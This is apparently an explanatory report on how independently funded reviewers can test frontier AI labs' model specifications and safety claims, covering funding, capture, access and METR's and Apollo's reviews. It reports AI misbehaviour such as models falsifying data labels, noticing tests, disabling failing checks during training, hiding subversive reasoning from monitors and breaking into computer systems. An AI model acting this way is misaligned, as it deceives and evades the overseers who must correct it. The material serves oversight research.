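# Independently Funded Adversarial Review of Frontier AI Labs: Institutional Designs

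## What outside review of an AI lab is and how it can fail

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, are companies that train some of the most capable AI models. They publish rules for how their models should behave and arguments that the models are safe enough to train, use and sell. In an outside review, people who do not work for the lab examine those rules and arguments. Some reviewers test the models, while others only check whether the written reasoning is coherent.

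The case for outside review starts from the fact that a lab writes its own rules, makes its own safety claims, keeps most of the evidence and benefits if people believe those claims. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a structural conflict of interest: the company that must decide whether a model is too risky to release is also racing to release it, and its safety teams can come under pressure to narrow their questions or sign off early. The paper also mentions groupthink, in which members of close-knit teams keep doubts quiet and explain warnings away. Groupthink can leave a lab wrong for a long time even if everyone there is honest.

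A lab can invite outside reviewers and still control the review. Labs largely decide what gets assessed, who runs the tests, who pays, what the public sees and how to interpret the results, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). The main task in designing a review body is to take some of those decisions away from the lab while keeping its cooperation.

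### The documents under review

A **model specification** is a lab's written statement of how its model should behave. OpenAI's version, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that nobody can override the hard rule against helping a user make a bomb, but a user can override the default against abuse by asking the model to roast them. OpenAI's own staff write and approve the text, and the company admits that its models do not yet fully follow it.

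Reviewers can check whether the rules in such a document conflict. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), the equivalent text for Anthropic's Claude models, warns that it is probably unclear or even contradictory in places. Reviewers can also check whether the model follows the rules. Some of the rules are promises about the company. OpenAI's document commits the company never to use system messages (standing instructions the model receives before the user's) to deliberately compromise the model's objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. An outsider with only the published text and a chat window would struggle to check whether OpenAI keeps that commitment.

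A **safety claim** is a lab's assertion, with supporting evidence, that a model or practice keeps a stated risk acceptably low. One of the numbered claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", where misalignment means that a model pursues ends its makers did not intend. Another is "Threat modeling is sufficient", which amounts to saying that the company has not overlooked an important way for things to go wrong. It seems hard for a company to establish this without outside review.

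A **risk report** sets out a lab's safety claims and evidence for a period or a group of models. Anthropic's August report covers February to July 2026 and is 186 pages long, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). In the report, the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

**Adversarial review** is review by people whose task is to find errors, gaps and counterexamples. The clearest recent example is the review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In the report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of the argument rested on an internal survey about use of the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing,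 and noted its own earlier finding that people's answers to such surveys are poorly calibrated. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument left out the important possibility that AI could substantially speed up AI research well before automating it completely.

METR nevertheless agreed with Anthropic's conclusion, but on other grounds, including its own test results and the absence of any public report of the model automating a key field. It would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the report alone. A reader told only that an outside body had "agreed that risk was very low" would have missed nearly everything useful in the review.

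### Who reviews, and for what purpose

Labs do find their own mistakes and sometimes publish them. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors, and it downgraded its own February verdict as a result (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). This is decent evidence that self-review has some value, although the gap had lasted eleven months.

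In a second episode, preparing for outside review led a lab to an incident that its own search had missed. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) recounts that the search missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed only while assembling material to share with METR. They found a fourth incident in that set before METR had given any opinion. The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

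An outsider takes neither pay nor instructions from the lab, though it may still need the lab's permission to see anything. A hired contractor may do excellent work but is not quite an outsider, because the lab pays its fee and agrees its scope. Embedded evaluators, outside reviewers who work inside a lab with access to some or all of what its staff can see, may or may not be outsiders in this sense. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names both METR and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and says that an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is hard to achieve because an evaluator that studies frontier models cannot operate without them.

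Purpose matters as much as status. Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's records, technology and claims, to give assurance that information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. An audit therefore needs a standard, or at least a claim precise enough to check. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doubts that AI has either. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra argues that labs' claims about losing control of AI are too high-level and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that outsiders should focus on forming hypotheses about risk and producing new evidence. Adversarial review can handle vague claims better than an audit can, because reviewers can report as a finding that a claim is too vague to test.

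Certification ends in a yes or a no, and a yes benefits the company. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* explains that under a pilot scheme in Connecticut, a certificate from an approved body would help a developer in court. Advice goes to the lab, usually in private, and the lab may ignore it. These activities can overlap. METR's review of the February risk report, published in May 2026, included suggestions for a better survey. Doing this once is harmless, but a reviewer who designs this year's survey and then criticises next year's results is partly judging its own work.

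Adversarial review does not replace the lab's own safety work, as the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, rightly says of third-party assessment in general. The reviewer reads, tests and objects, but the lab's staff still have to fix the problems the reviewer finds.

### Four decisions

Every arrangement for outside review has to settle who pays the reviewer, who picks them, what they may see, and what they may publish. Who picks the reviewer may matter as much as who pays, though people tend to concentrate on the money. Suppose ten honest reviewers, all paid from a neutral fund, differ only in how much evidence it takes to satisfy them. If the lab chooses, it can pick the one who is easiest to satisfy without anyone acting improperly. Brundage and colleagues want standardised terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor.

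A reviewer's access depends partly on how much time the reviewer is given. Kalkar and colleagues note that labs have demanded very short turnarounds, and a week with full records may be less useful than two months with half of them.

The lab often keeps a redaction right, a contractual or legal power to remove material from the published report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) disclosed that Anthropic could have cut any part of the text or vetoed all of it. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. That is to Anthropic's credit, but the same arrangement would have let a company with more to hide block publication.

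### Routes of capture

Capture is the drift of a reviewer towards the interests of those it reviews, or of those who control its money, staff, access or mandate. It usually happens gradually, through judgement calls that each look reasonable at the time, rather than through bribery, which is rare and fairly easy to forbid.

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) describes evaluator capture as the risk that an evaluator's dependence on revenue from the companies it evaluates will make its information less valuable, and compares it with the credit-rating agencies that took fees from bond issuers before 2008. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) includes a ban on payments that depend on the result among its minimum conditions for independence. Even with a flat fee, however, the evaluator's income over several years still depends on its findings if the lab can decline to renew the contract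 after a harsh report.

**Need for continued access.** There are only a handful of frontier labs, so a specialist evaluator that loses access to two of them has lost much of its subject, whereas a reviewer who falls out with one hospital can study another. Kalkar and colleagues write that independent evaluation currently depends on the goodwill of this small group of companies. The pressure to keep that goodwill is the same for a charity as for a paid contractor, but it is easy to overlook in a reviewer that takes no industry money.

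**Movement of staff.** Most expertise in frontier AI safety sits inside the companies that build the models, according to a piece in Fortune (2026). Review bodies will therefore hire from labs, and their staff may hope to work at one later. Brundage and colleagues propose cooling-off periods for moves in both directions. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* is more lenient, relying mainly on disclosure and management of conflicts because excluding everyone with past connections to a developer would be impractical and probably undesirable. That seems right for past connections, but disclosure does little about future ones, because a form cannot record a job that a reviewer only hopes to get.

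**Shared outlook.** People who trained in the same places and read the same papers tend to worry about the same things. In a study of how the AI industry captures its regulators, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) found that influence over ideas and framing was among the most common mechanisms. The terms of the work can also narrow what reviewers examine. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) relays a concern that the conditions of outside assessment favour quick, quantitative tests over slower study of social effects. A reviewer who shares the lab's picture of risk can still catch a miscounted survey answer, but will probably miss a danger that neither has considered. Rotating reviewers between companies would reduce familiarity, but each newcomer would have to learn the lab's systems from scratch.

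**Political control of the mandate.** Governments can make a reviewer independent of the labs but then control it themselves. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill before the US Congress since July 2026, would have bodies licensed through the Department of Commerce assess large developers every six months, and whoever grants the licences may be able to withhold them. Kalkar and colleagues argue that lawmakers should set the criteria for which systems need review, so that evaluators cannot impose their own agenda. That is a reasonable safeguard against ideological reviewers, but it gives control to politicians, who also have agendas. Birhane and colleagues go further and describe large AI companies and governments as joint forces in regulatory capture, with "national interest" among their most common justifications. If they are right, a lab can influence its reviewer through the government.

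Closing only one of these routes helps little. Suppose a donor gives a hypothetical review body, the Alder Institute, enough money for twenty years. Alder takes no money from any lab, but its twelve reviewers study one lab's models under an agreement that the lab renews each January. In November they discover that one of the lab's safety claims rests on a test that the model could recognise as a test. The lab's staff politely ask for another round of checks, which would delay the report until February, and they mention the renewal. Alder agrees to wait, and in December the lab releases the model with the claim unchallenged.

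Suppose parliament gives Alder a legal right of access, so the lab can no longer shut it out, but the same law lets a minister choose the institute's topics each year. The minister wants the lab to build a data centre in the country, and leaves this topic off the list. Even if the minister were scrupulous, seven of the twelve reviewers might have come from the lab, and might find the test convincing because they helped design it.

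### Three tests

A design passes the **capture test** if nobody with a stake in the verdict can distort it through any of the five routes: money, access, staff, outlook or mandate. Few designs will pass, so it is more useful to ask which routes stay open and who could use them.

The **access test** is whether the reviewer can see enough to find a fault if one exists. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. Auditors succeeded only when they had the training data and the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. The team that could only question the model failed. This is a single experiment with an artificial fault, but most outside reviewers have the same limited access as the team that failed.

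To pass the **confidentiality test**, a design must protect legitimate secrets and still let the public learn what the reviewer found and why. Anthropic says that parts of its safety evidence could help malicious actors or are commercially sensitive, and the first reason for secrecy is hard to dispute.

The tests conflict with each other. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and their review was published without cuts. METR saw far more for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could freely publish its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR also drew on this access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), where it agreed that catastrophic risk was low but thought that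 the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Outside scientists have to judge which side was right about the threshold without much of the evidence. Redactions on this scale also make capture harder to detect because, as Cotra argues, other scientists can use published evidence to tell a hard-hitting evaluator from an overly friendly one.

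## How a reviewer tests a specification or a safety claim

In a full adversarial review, the reviewers break the document into separate claims, list the evidence each claim needs, look for counterexamples, ask the lab to reply, and publish whatever the two sides still dispute. The steps are the same for a model specification and a safety claim, but the evidence is very different.

### The procedure

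Breaking the document into narrow statements matters because they are easier to prove wrong. A lab can defend a general statement, such as "our model is safe", against almost any single finding. Apollo Research, an evaluator that specialises in models that covertly work against their developers, wants to build whole assessments this way. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims.

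Before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR (2026) evaluated whether using the model would now dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR also stated that it had not assessed whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its own policies or whether the model had particular alignment properties. Without that statement, a reader could easily have mistaken the evaluation for a general verdict on the model.

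The two questions need different evidence. METR could investigate what the model would contribute to research by giving it hard tasks, and METR had ten business days to run five. One was a constrained version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. No test of the finished model can show how fast Anthropic's research was moving some months earlier, so a reviewer needs company records and interviews to answer that question.

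Writing the list before reading the lab's evidence makes the gaps easier to see. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey, and METR recommended that the company also report other kinds of evidence that would give earlier signs of progress.

A reviewer looks for a counterexample to an argument, meaning a case in which all the evidence is true but the conclusion is false. METR raised one when it objected that Anthropic had overlooked partial automation. Even if Anthropic's staff were right that the model could not replace a researcher, partial automation could still have sped up research enough to be dangerous.

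The lab's reply is useful because its staff know things that the reviewers do not. After hearing from Anthropic, Jurkovic and colleagues clarified some wording and improved part of their methodology. But the chance to reply also lets the lab fix its mistakes before anyone else hears of them. METR (2026) addressed this by reviewing both the 11 February version of Anthropic's sabotage risk report and the 3 March revision, then publishing both reviews with an appendix on the differences.

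METR did the same with the section on automated research in the February risk report, and it advised readers to use the original review, which covers the text METR first received. The updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, so the lab's changes did not resolve the main objection.

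The Opus 5.5 evaluation ended differently. METR drafted a summary for Anthropic's system card, the document that a lab publishes with a new model. Anthropic could edit the summary, and METR signed off on the final text. The two may have had nothing to disagree about in this case, but the last step of the procedure needs a place to record disagreement, and a text that both sides must approve has no obvious place for it.

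### Three tests for a specification

The claims in a model specification are its rules, and a reviewer can test them in three ways.

A reviewer can look for situations in which the model cannot obey two rules at once. Suppose a specification tells the model always to explain a refusal and never to reveal the instructions of the business that deploys it. A shop instructs the model not to discuss competitors, and a customer asks where else to buy a kettle. The only true explanation for refusing is the shop's instruction, so the model must break one of the rules. Ranking the rules solves this if the two have different ranks.

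A reviewer can also look for cases that the rules do not settle. A specification might require balanced answers on contested questions without making clear whether a question counts as contested when voters disagree about it but scientists do not. Two models could then both follow the rule and give different answers.

The remaining test measures how often the model breaks its rules. The reviewer writes prompts to which a rule clearly applies, collects the model's answers and counts the violations.

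*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025), whose authors include Anthropic staff, is the largest published attempt at the first two tests. The researchers generated more than 300,000 scenarios that force a model to choose between two legitimate values, such as full candour and kindness. They gave the scenarios to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI and scored how strongly each answer favoured each value. The models diverged significantly in more than 70,000 scenarios.

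The researchers reasoned that if capable models disagree about a case, the written rules probably do not settle it. To check this, they measured how often OpenAI's models broke OpenAI's published specification. Violations were 5 to 13 times as common in the scenarios where models disagreed most. They also found principles that contradict each other, rules too coarse to separate a good answer from a mediocre one, and wording that models interpret in different ways.

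With this method, a small team could read only the few hundred dilemmas, out of 300,000, that divide the models most and work out which rule is at fault. The disagreement is weaker as evidence that a rule is at fault, because the twelve models come from companies with different rules, and two clear specifications can require different answers. The violation counts are also uncertain. Other AI models judged whether an answer broke the rules, and they agreed with each other only moderately, so some "violations" may be fair readings of an unclear rule.

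The method can also miss faults, because models trained on similar text may all give the same answer to a question the specification leaves open. The study focuses on rules about a model's character and suggests extending the method to rules on safety and capabilities, where a gap could do more damage.

Anthropic staff helped find faults in a competitor's specification, which is a little awkward. But anyone with access to the models could generate new scenarios and repeat the exercise, so the method does not depend on trusting Anthropic's staff.

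*SpecEval* (2025), from a team led by Stanford researchers, tests whether models follow their developers' specifications. The researchers split each specification into individual statements, generated prompts to test each one, and used the developer's own models to judge whether its model's answers complied. They call this three-way consistency, because the specification, the model that answers and the model that judges should all agree. Across 16 models from six developers and more than 100 statements, they found compliance gaps of up to 20 percent.

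Using the developer's own model as the judge is a clever choice for an adversarial review, because when that model finds a violation, the lab cannot easily complain that an outsider misunderstood its rules. A pass is much weaker evidence, because a model that misreads a rule when answering may misread it the same way when judging. The paper describes consistency as a minimum baseline, which seems right.

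None of these tests can determine whether a rule is good. A specification could require a model to flatter users whenever the business deploying it asks. That rule is clear, it need not conflict with anything else, and a model could follow it every time. Reviewers can still apply the rule to an awkward case, such as a user about to invest their savings in a hopeless business, and ask whether the lab accepts the result. If it does, the reviewers have found a disagreement about values. Their skill at testing models gives them no special authority to resolve it, but they can publish the case and let others judge.

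### METR's reviews of the August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with less confidence than before. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's best task-based tests had saturated, meaning that models now score too well for the tests to reveal much. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic also saw signs that AI was accelerating research. The argument therefore came to depend on how much the company's research had sped up. Anthropic's safety policy sets an early-warning threshold for this at roughly double the pace of progress before AI assistance.

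In its review of 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These findings are compatible because a warning threshold should be set low enough that models cross it well before a catastrophe becomes likely. The safety claim and the threshold claim need different evidence, and a single overall verdict would have hidden the disagreement about the threshold.

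The dispute over the threshold was partly about wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic's public report described AI as having significantly sped up the company's research, though "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR could read, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

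METR made its own estimate of the pace in an assessment published the same day. Most of the team concluded that by October, Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times. Part of the evidence was a composite of many benchmark scores, which had been rising at about 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under other assumptions about task difficulty, most of which fitted the data about equally well, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9.

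METR could include models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. With public models alone, a sceptic could still argue that there had been a single jump rather than a lasting change in pace.

METR also saw informal polls in which staff said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. It treated the polls as very loose evidence, consistent with its criticism of the February survey. A researcher who sets up an experiment in an hour may still wait days for the result.

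Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thinks Anthropic had crossed the threshold by the time of METR's report. METR's formal review is more cautious and concerns the models of July. The threshold refers to progress before AI assistance, but METR's baseline runs to October 2025, by which time engineers were already using AI to write code. The speedup could well be larger when measured against an earlier baseline.

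The benchmark estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9, so they cannot show whether the true figure is above or below two. METR's narrower complaint still seems well founded, since the public sentence sounded more certain than the private one. A doubling is also a poor threshold for triggering an early warning if nobody can measure the pace of research to within a factor of two.

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed the report's section on misalignment on 20 October. Anthropic had raised its rating for that risk after the recent cybersecurity incidents. The reviewers described their work as relatively lightweight because they relied only on the internal version of the report and had agreed to the job before Anthropic announced broader access for evaluators. Such a review can find weak inferences, missing scenarios and inconsistent numbers, but the reviewers have to take many factual statements on trust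 and cannot find a transcript that the lab left out. That may be acceptable for a claim such as "Threat modeling is sufficient", which a good critic can test mainly with imagination. It is much less acceptable for "Expected harm from known misalignment is low", which depends on what the company knows.

### A worked example: Apollo's four claims at OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, including Apollo Research. A team of six from Apollo is to spend four months inside the company, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). The assessment began in November and should end around mid-March 2027. As of 4 December, Apollo had published its plans and terms but no findings.

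The assessment concerns **subversion**, which Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) defines as a model's attempt to undermine its own alignment and control mechanisms or those of its successors. For example, a model might switch off the software monitoring it. Subversion is narrower than **scheming**, the covert and strategic pursuit of goals that the developers did not intend.

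*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues, 2024) sketched how a developer could make a structured case that a model was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by scheming. Its contributors came from Apollo, METR, the UK government's AI Safety Institute and elsewhere. One of the arguments it proposed was that the model was not capable of scheming. Apollo showed in the same year that frontier models could scheme in controlled settings, so a developer now has to make the harder argument that its models do not tend to scheme, or that someone would notice if they did. Apollo's four claims follow this newer approach. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces OpenAI's wording of them.

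One claim is that training did not incentivise subversion. Reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results, can incentivise it by accident, for example when a model scores higher because it disabled a failing check. To refute the claim, Apollo could search the training records for such episodes, then compare saved versions of the model to see whether the behaviour became more common during training. The comparison matters because a single rewarded episode among millions may have had no effect.

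In earlier joint work, Apollo and OpenAI found that models can increasingly favour the preferences of whatever grades them over users' instructions as reinforcement learning progresses. This could plausibly lead to subversion, though it is not subversion itself. A test of the finished model would come too late to reveal the cause. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point about recent incidents that arose much earlier in development. METR has a related assignment at OpenAI to look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed.

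Another claim is that strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour) do not elicit subversion. One well-designed scenario in which the model repeatedly sabotages its monitor would refute this claim, but failing to find one may be very weak evidence for it. When Apollo Research tested GPT-6 Astra in September, the model falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs, against 36% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra remarked in 41 to 51% of samples that it might be in a test. Apollo had only three days, and it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

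The word "strong" is therefore a separate claim, which a reviewer could challenge by training a model to subvert its developers and checking whether the evaluations catch it. If they don't, a clean result for the real model is worth little. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is working on a similar problem. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of how well OpenAI's internal evaluations capture behaviours such as deception and manipulation.

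A reviewer other than Apollo is useful here because Apollo has a stake in some of the tests. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) explains that the two organisations developed evaluations for scheming together. If OpenAI relies on those evaluations to support its claim, Apollo would be judging partly its own work as the reviewer.

The third claim is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. A single confirmed attempt in OpenAI's logs would refute it, but an attempt could be hard to confirm. For example, a model that deletes a log file may only have been tidying up. Reviewers would want to see what the model wrote before the deletion and whether it also deleted harmless files.

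Confirming the claim is far harder than refuting it. If reviewers read a random sample of *n* transcripts and find no attempts, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. A clean sample of 30,000 transcripts is therefore compatible with a rate of one in 10,000, which would mean 10,000 attempts if the company had 100 million transcripts. The calculation also assumes that the reviewers recognise every attempt they read and that the logs are complete. The second assumption is not safe, because Anthropic's first search for its cybersecurity incidents unintentionally missed a set of transcripts. Automated monitors can read far more transcripts than a human team can, but the reviewers then need to test the monitors.

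The last claim is that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read it. One act of subversion with innocent-looking reasoning would be a counterexample. Apollo could try to produce one by instructing a model to get around a safeguard while keeping its written reasoning clean. If the model succeeded, that would show that detection depends on the model revealing what it is doing.

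OpenAI's word "detectable" makes its claim weaker than the corresponding one in Apollo's October list, which is that subversive reasoning would be *detected*. If a monitor covers only half of the company's internal use, incriminating reasoning in the other half is detectable but goes undetected. Reviewers could refute the stronger claim by planting examples of subversive reasoning among ordinary records and counting how many OpenAI's monitors flag.

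The four claims support one another, so it would make sense to test the detectability claim early. If models can subvert their developers without leaving a trace in their reasoning, clean internal logs are much weaker evidence, and so are clean results on evaluations that models can recognise.

Apollo plans to publish one report on training incentives and another on the other three claims, each with a possibly long list of the questions it could not assess. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warn in the same article that the limited access could leave Apollo without a definitive result. Even with this narrow scope, Apollo could refute OpenAI's claim about training by finding that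 the part it examined rewarded subversion. If it finds nothing there, the claim remains untested for the rest of that model's training and for every other model.

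## How AI reviewers are paid now

No standing fund pays for outside review of frontier labs. Evaluators rely on donations, free use of the labs' models, a few government contracts and, in some cases, fees from the labs. They differ mostly in which kinds of lab money they refuse.

### METR and AVERI

METR relies mainly on donations. Its first large funding came through the Audacious Project, an initiative of the conference organisation TED. METR also acknowledges support from foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, pooled funds such as those of Longview Philanthropy, and the UK government's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office on assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Having so many donors is good protection for METR's independence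 as long as none of them supplies most of the money.

METR has taken no funding from AI companies, and it cannot accept donations that employees of frontier labs make or direct. The ban on employee donations probably costs METR a lot of money, since many well-paid lab staff worry about AI risk. But without it, a lab's founders could get around the rule on company money by funding METR with their own.

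METR takes free tokens from labs and uses them for evaluations, research and engineering. Tokens are the chunks of text by which labs measure and sell the use of their models. A reviewer has to run a model to test it, and it would be odd for the lab to charge for that. Tokens that METR uses to write its own software are much closer to a gift, because it would otherwise have to buy them. METR calls the free tokens "significant", which is too vague to show how much they are worth. *Financial Transparency*, by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, sets a better example by valuing the access MATS received from OpenAI in March 2026 at $120,000.

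METR needs much of its money for staff. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has written that labs' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models, so METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at a lab. In its *Progress Report* (2026) for donors, METR credits their support with helping it hire researchers from top PhD programmes, and mentions its "unprecedented access" to the labs' models and information. Because the labs grant that access, even METR's income from donors depends indirectly on their goodwill.

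METR's conflict-of-interest policy covers staff as well as money. METR promises to reduce conflicts where possible and to disclose the rest in its assessments of companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes the policy's main test. METR's staff write down the full details of a conflict and what the person with the conflict contributed, then ask whether a reasonable outsider who read this would have "materially less trust in the assessment". Barnes sold all of her OpenAI equity to minimise any real or perceived conflict with METR's work.

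AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, sets slightly different limits. Its founder, Miles Brundage, was lead author on *Frontier AI Auditing* and spent seven years at OpenAI. By January 2026 AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). The full sum would cover 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $460,000 per person per year. At the time, Brundage described AVERI as a think tank that did not want to conduct audits itself. It has since worked, unpaid, on an audit involving Google DeepMind.

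AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). It accepts API credits (prepaid use of a company's models) from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab. Unlike METR, it also accepts donations from lab employees who are not executives. Brundage told Kahn that these donors "know where the bodies are buried" and would love to see more accountability.

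Brundage has a point, because an employee who pays for scrutiny of their own employer is not obviously acting on its behalf. But the employee may own shares in the company, so a damaging audit could cost them money. METR's ban is also simpler to enforce, since nobody has to decide who counts as an executive.

Another of AVERI's donors, the AI Underwriting Company, insures against AI risks and writes standards that auditors could check compliance with. It stands to gain if audits become common, but that gives it no particular reason to want labs to pass them.

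### Evaluators that sell services to labs

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, does paid consulting for AI developers and tries to manage the resulting conflict of interest with rules. In *We are committed to transparency*, it promises to disclose what fraction of its revenue comes from consulting for profit-making developers and to say when paid work has informed its research. It keeps the right to publish insights that do not reveal confidential information, and has turned down contracts that restricted this right. It may withhold a finding to prevent a clear safety harm, for example until a developer has patched a vulnerability, but not to protect a company from competitive harm.

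The revenue figure is probably the most useful of these promises, but it would be more useful if FAR.AI broke it down by customer. Losing one lab's business would hurt an evaluator much more if that lab provided 40% of its income than if four labs provided 10% each.

Accenture will work on a far larger scale. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluation capacity. That averages at least $200 million a year from each, compared with the $6.5 million a year that AVERI hoped to raise. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, although it said in the same announcement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

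Accenture is also the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In an earlier partnership, the two companies set up a business group, involving about 30,000 Accenture staff, to bring Claude to other companies. Accenture therefore has a reason to want Claude to look safe even if its evaluation fee is completely secure.

### The September pledges and the open letter

Demand for evaluators rose sharply in September 2026. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever the others did. Mowshowitz recounts that Sam Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord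 requires less than Altman's pledge, and Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators plausibly satisfy the accord but not the pledge.

None of this settled who would pay the evaluators or where enough of them would come from. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) describes a search that went well beyond the existing safety groups. The defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models, and a former Trump adviser proposed the programmer John Carmack.

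On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, published an open letter with more than 100 signatories, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Several signatories run or work for evaluators, so they were partly setting terms for their own trade. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), they ask for five things:

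1. Labs should rely on evaluators that keep full editorial control and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern these evaluators or have other significant commercial business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
2. Labs should embed several evaluators with different expertise and viewpoints, and encourage them to share where their conclusions differ.
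3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should be able to speak to the lab's board without a filter, and the lab should redact only for a limited time and to protect critical interests such as security and privacy.
4. Labs should not be able to retaliate, in court or through funding, when an evaluator reaches an unflattering conclusion.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as the lab's own highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other third parties.

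The fourth condition is that evaluators have "funding mechanisms that give them confidence they will remain funded" after an unwelcome finding, but the signatories do not name a mechanism. A lab can grant access by opening an account, but a promise to keep paying a critic is hard to believe unless the lab has already handed over the money or cannot cancel the contract. Under the first condition, a lab may also pay its evaluator a flat fee. Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, announced the same day as the letter, could meet that requirement, but it seems to violate the ban on other significant business.

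Donations satisfy the fourth condition better because a lab cannot cancel them, but donors may also dislike a finding. Someone who gives to METR because they fear an AI catastrophe may be less willing to give again after a report that finds little danger. METR would be in a stronger position with several years of income in reserve, whoever had provided it.

### How METR ran its first Frontier Risk Report

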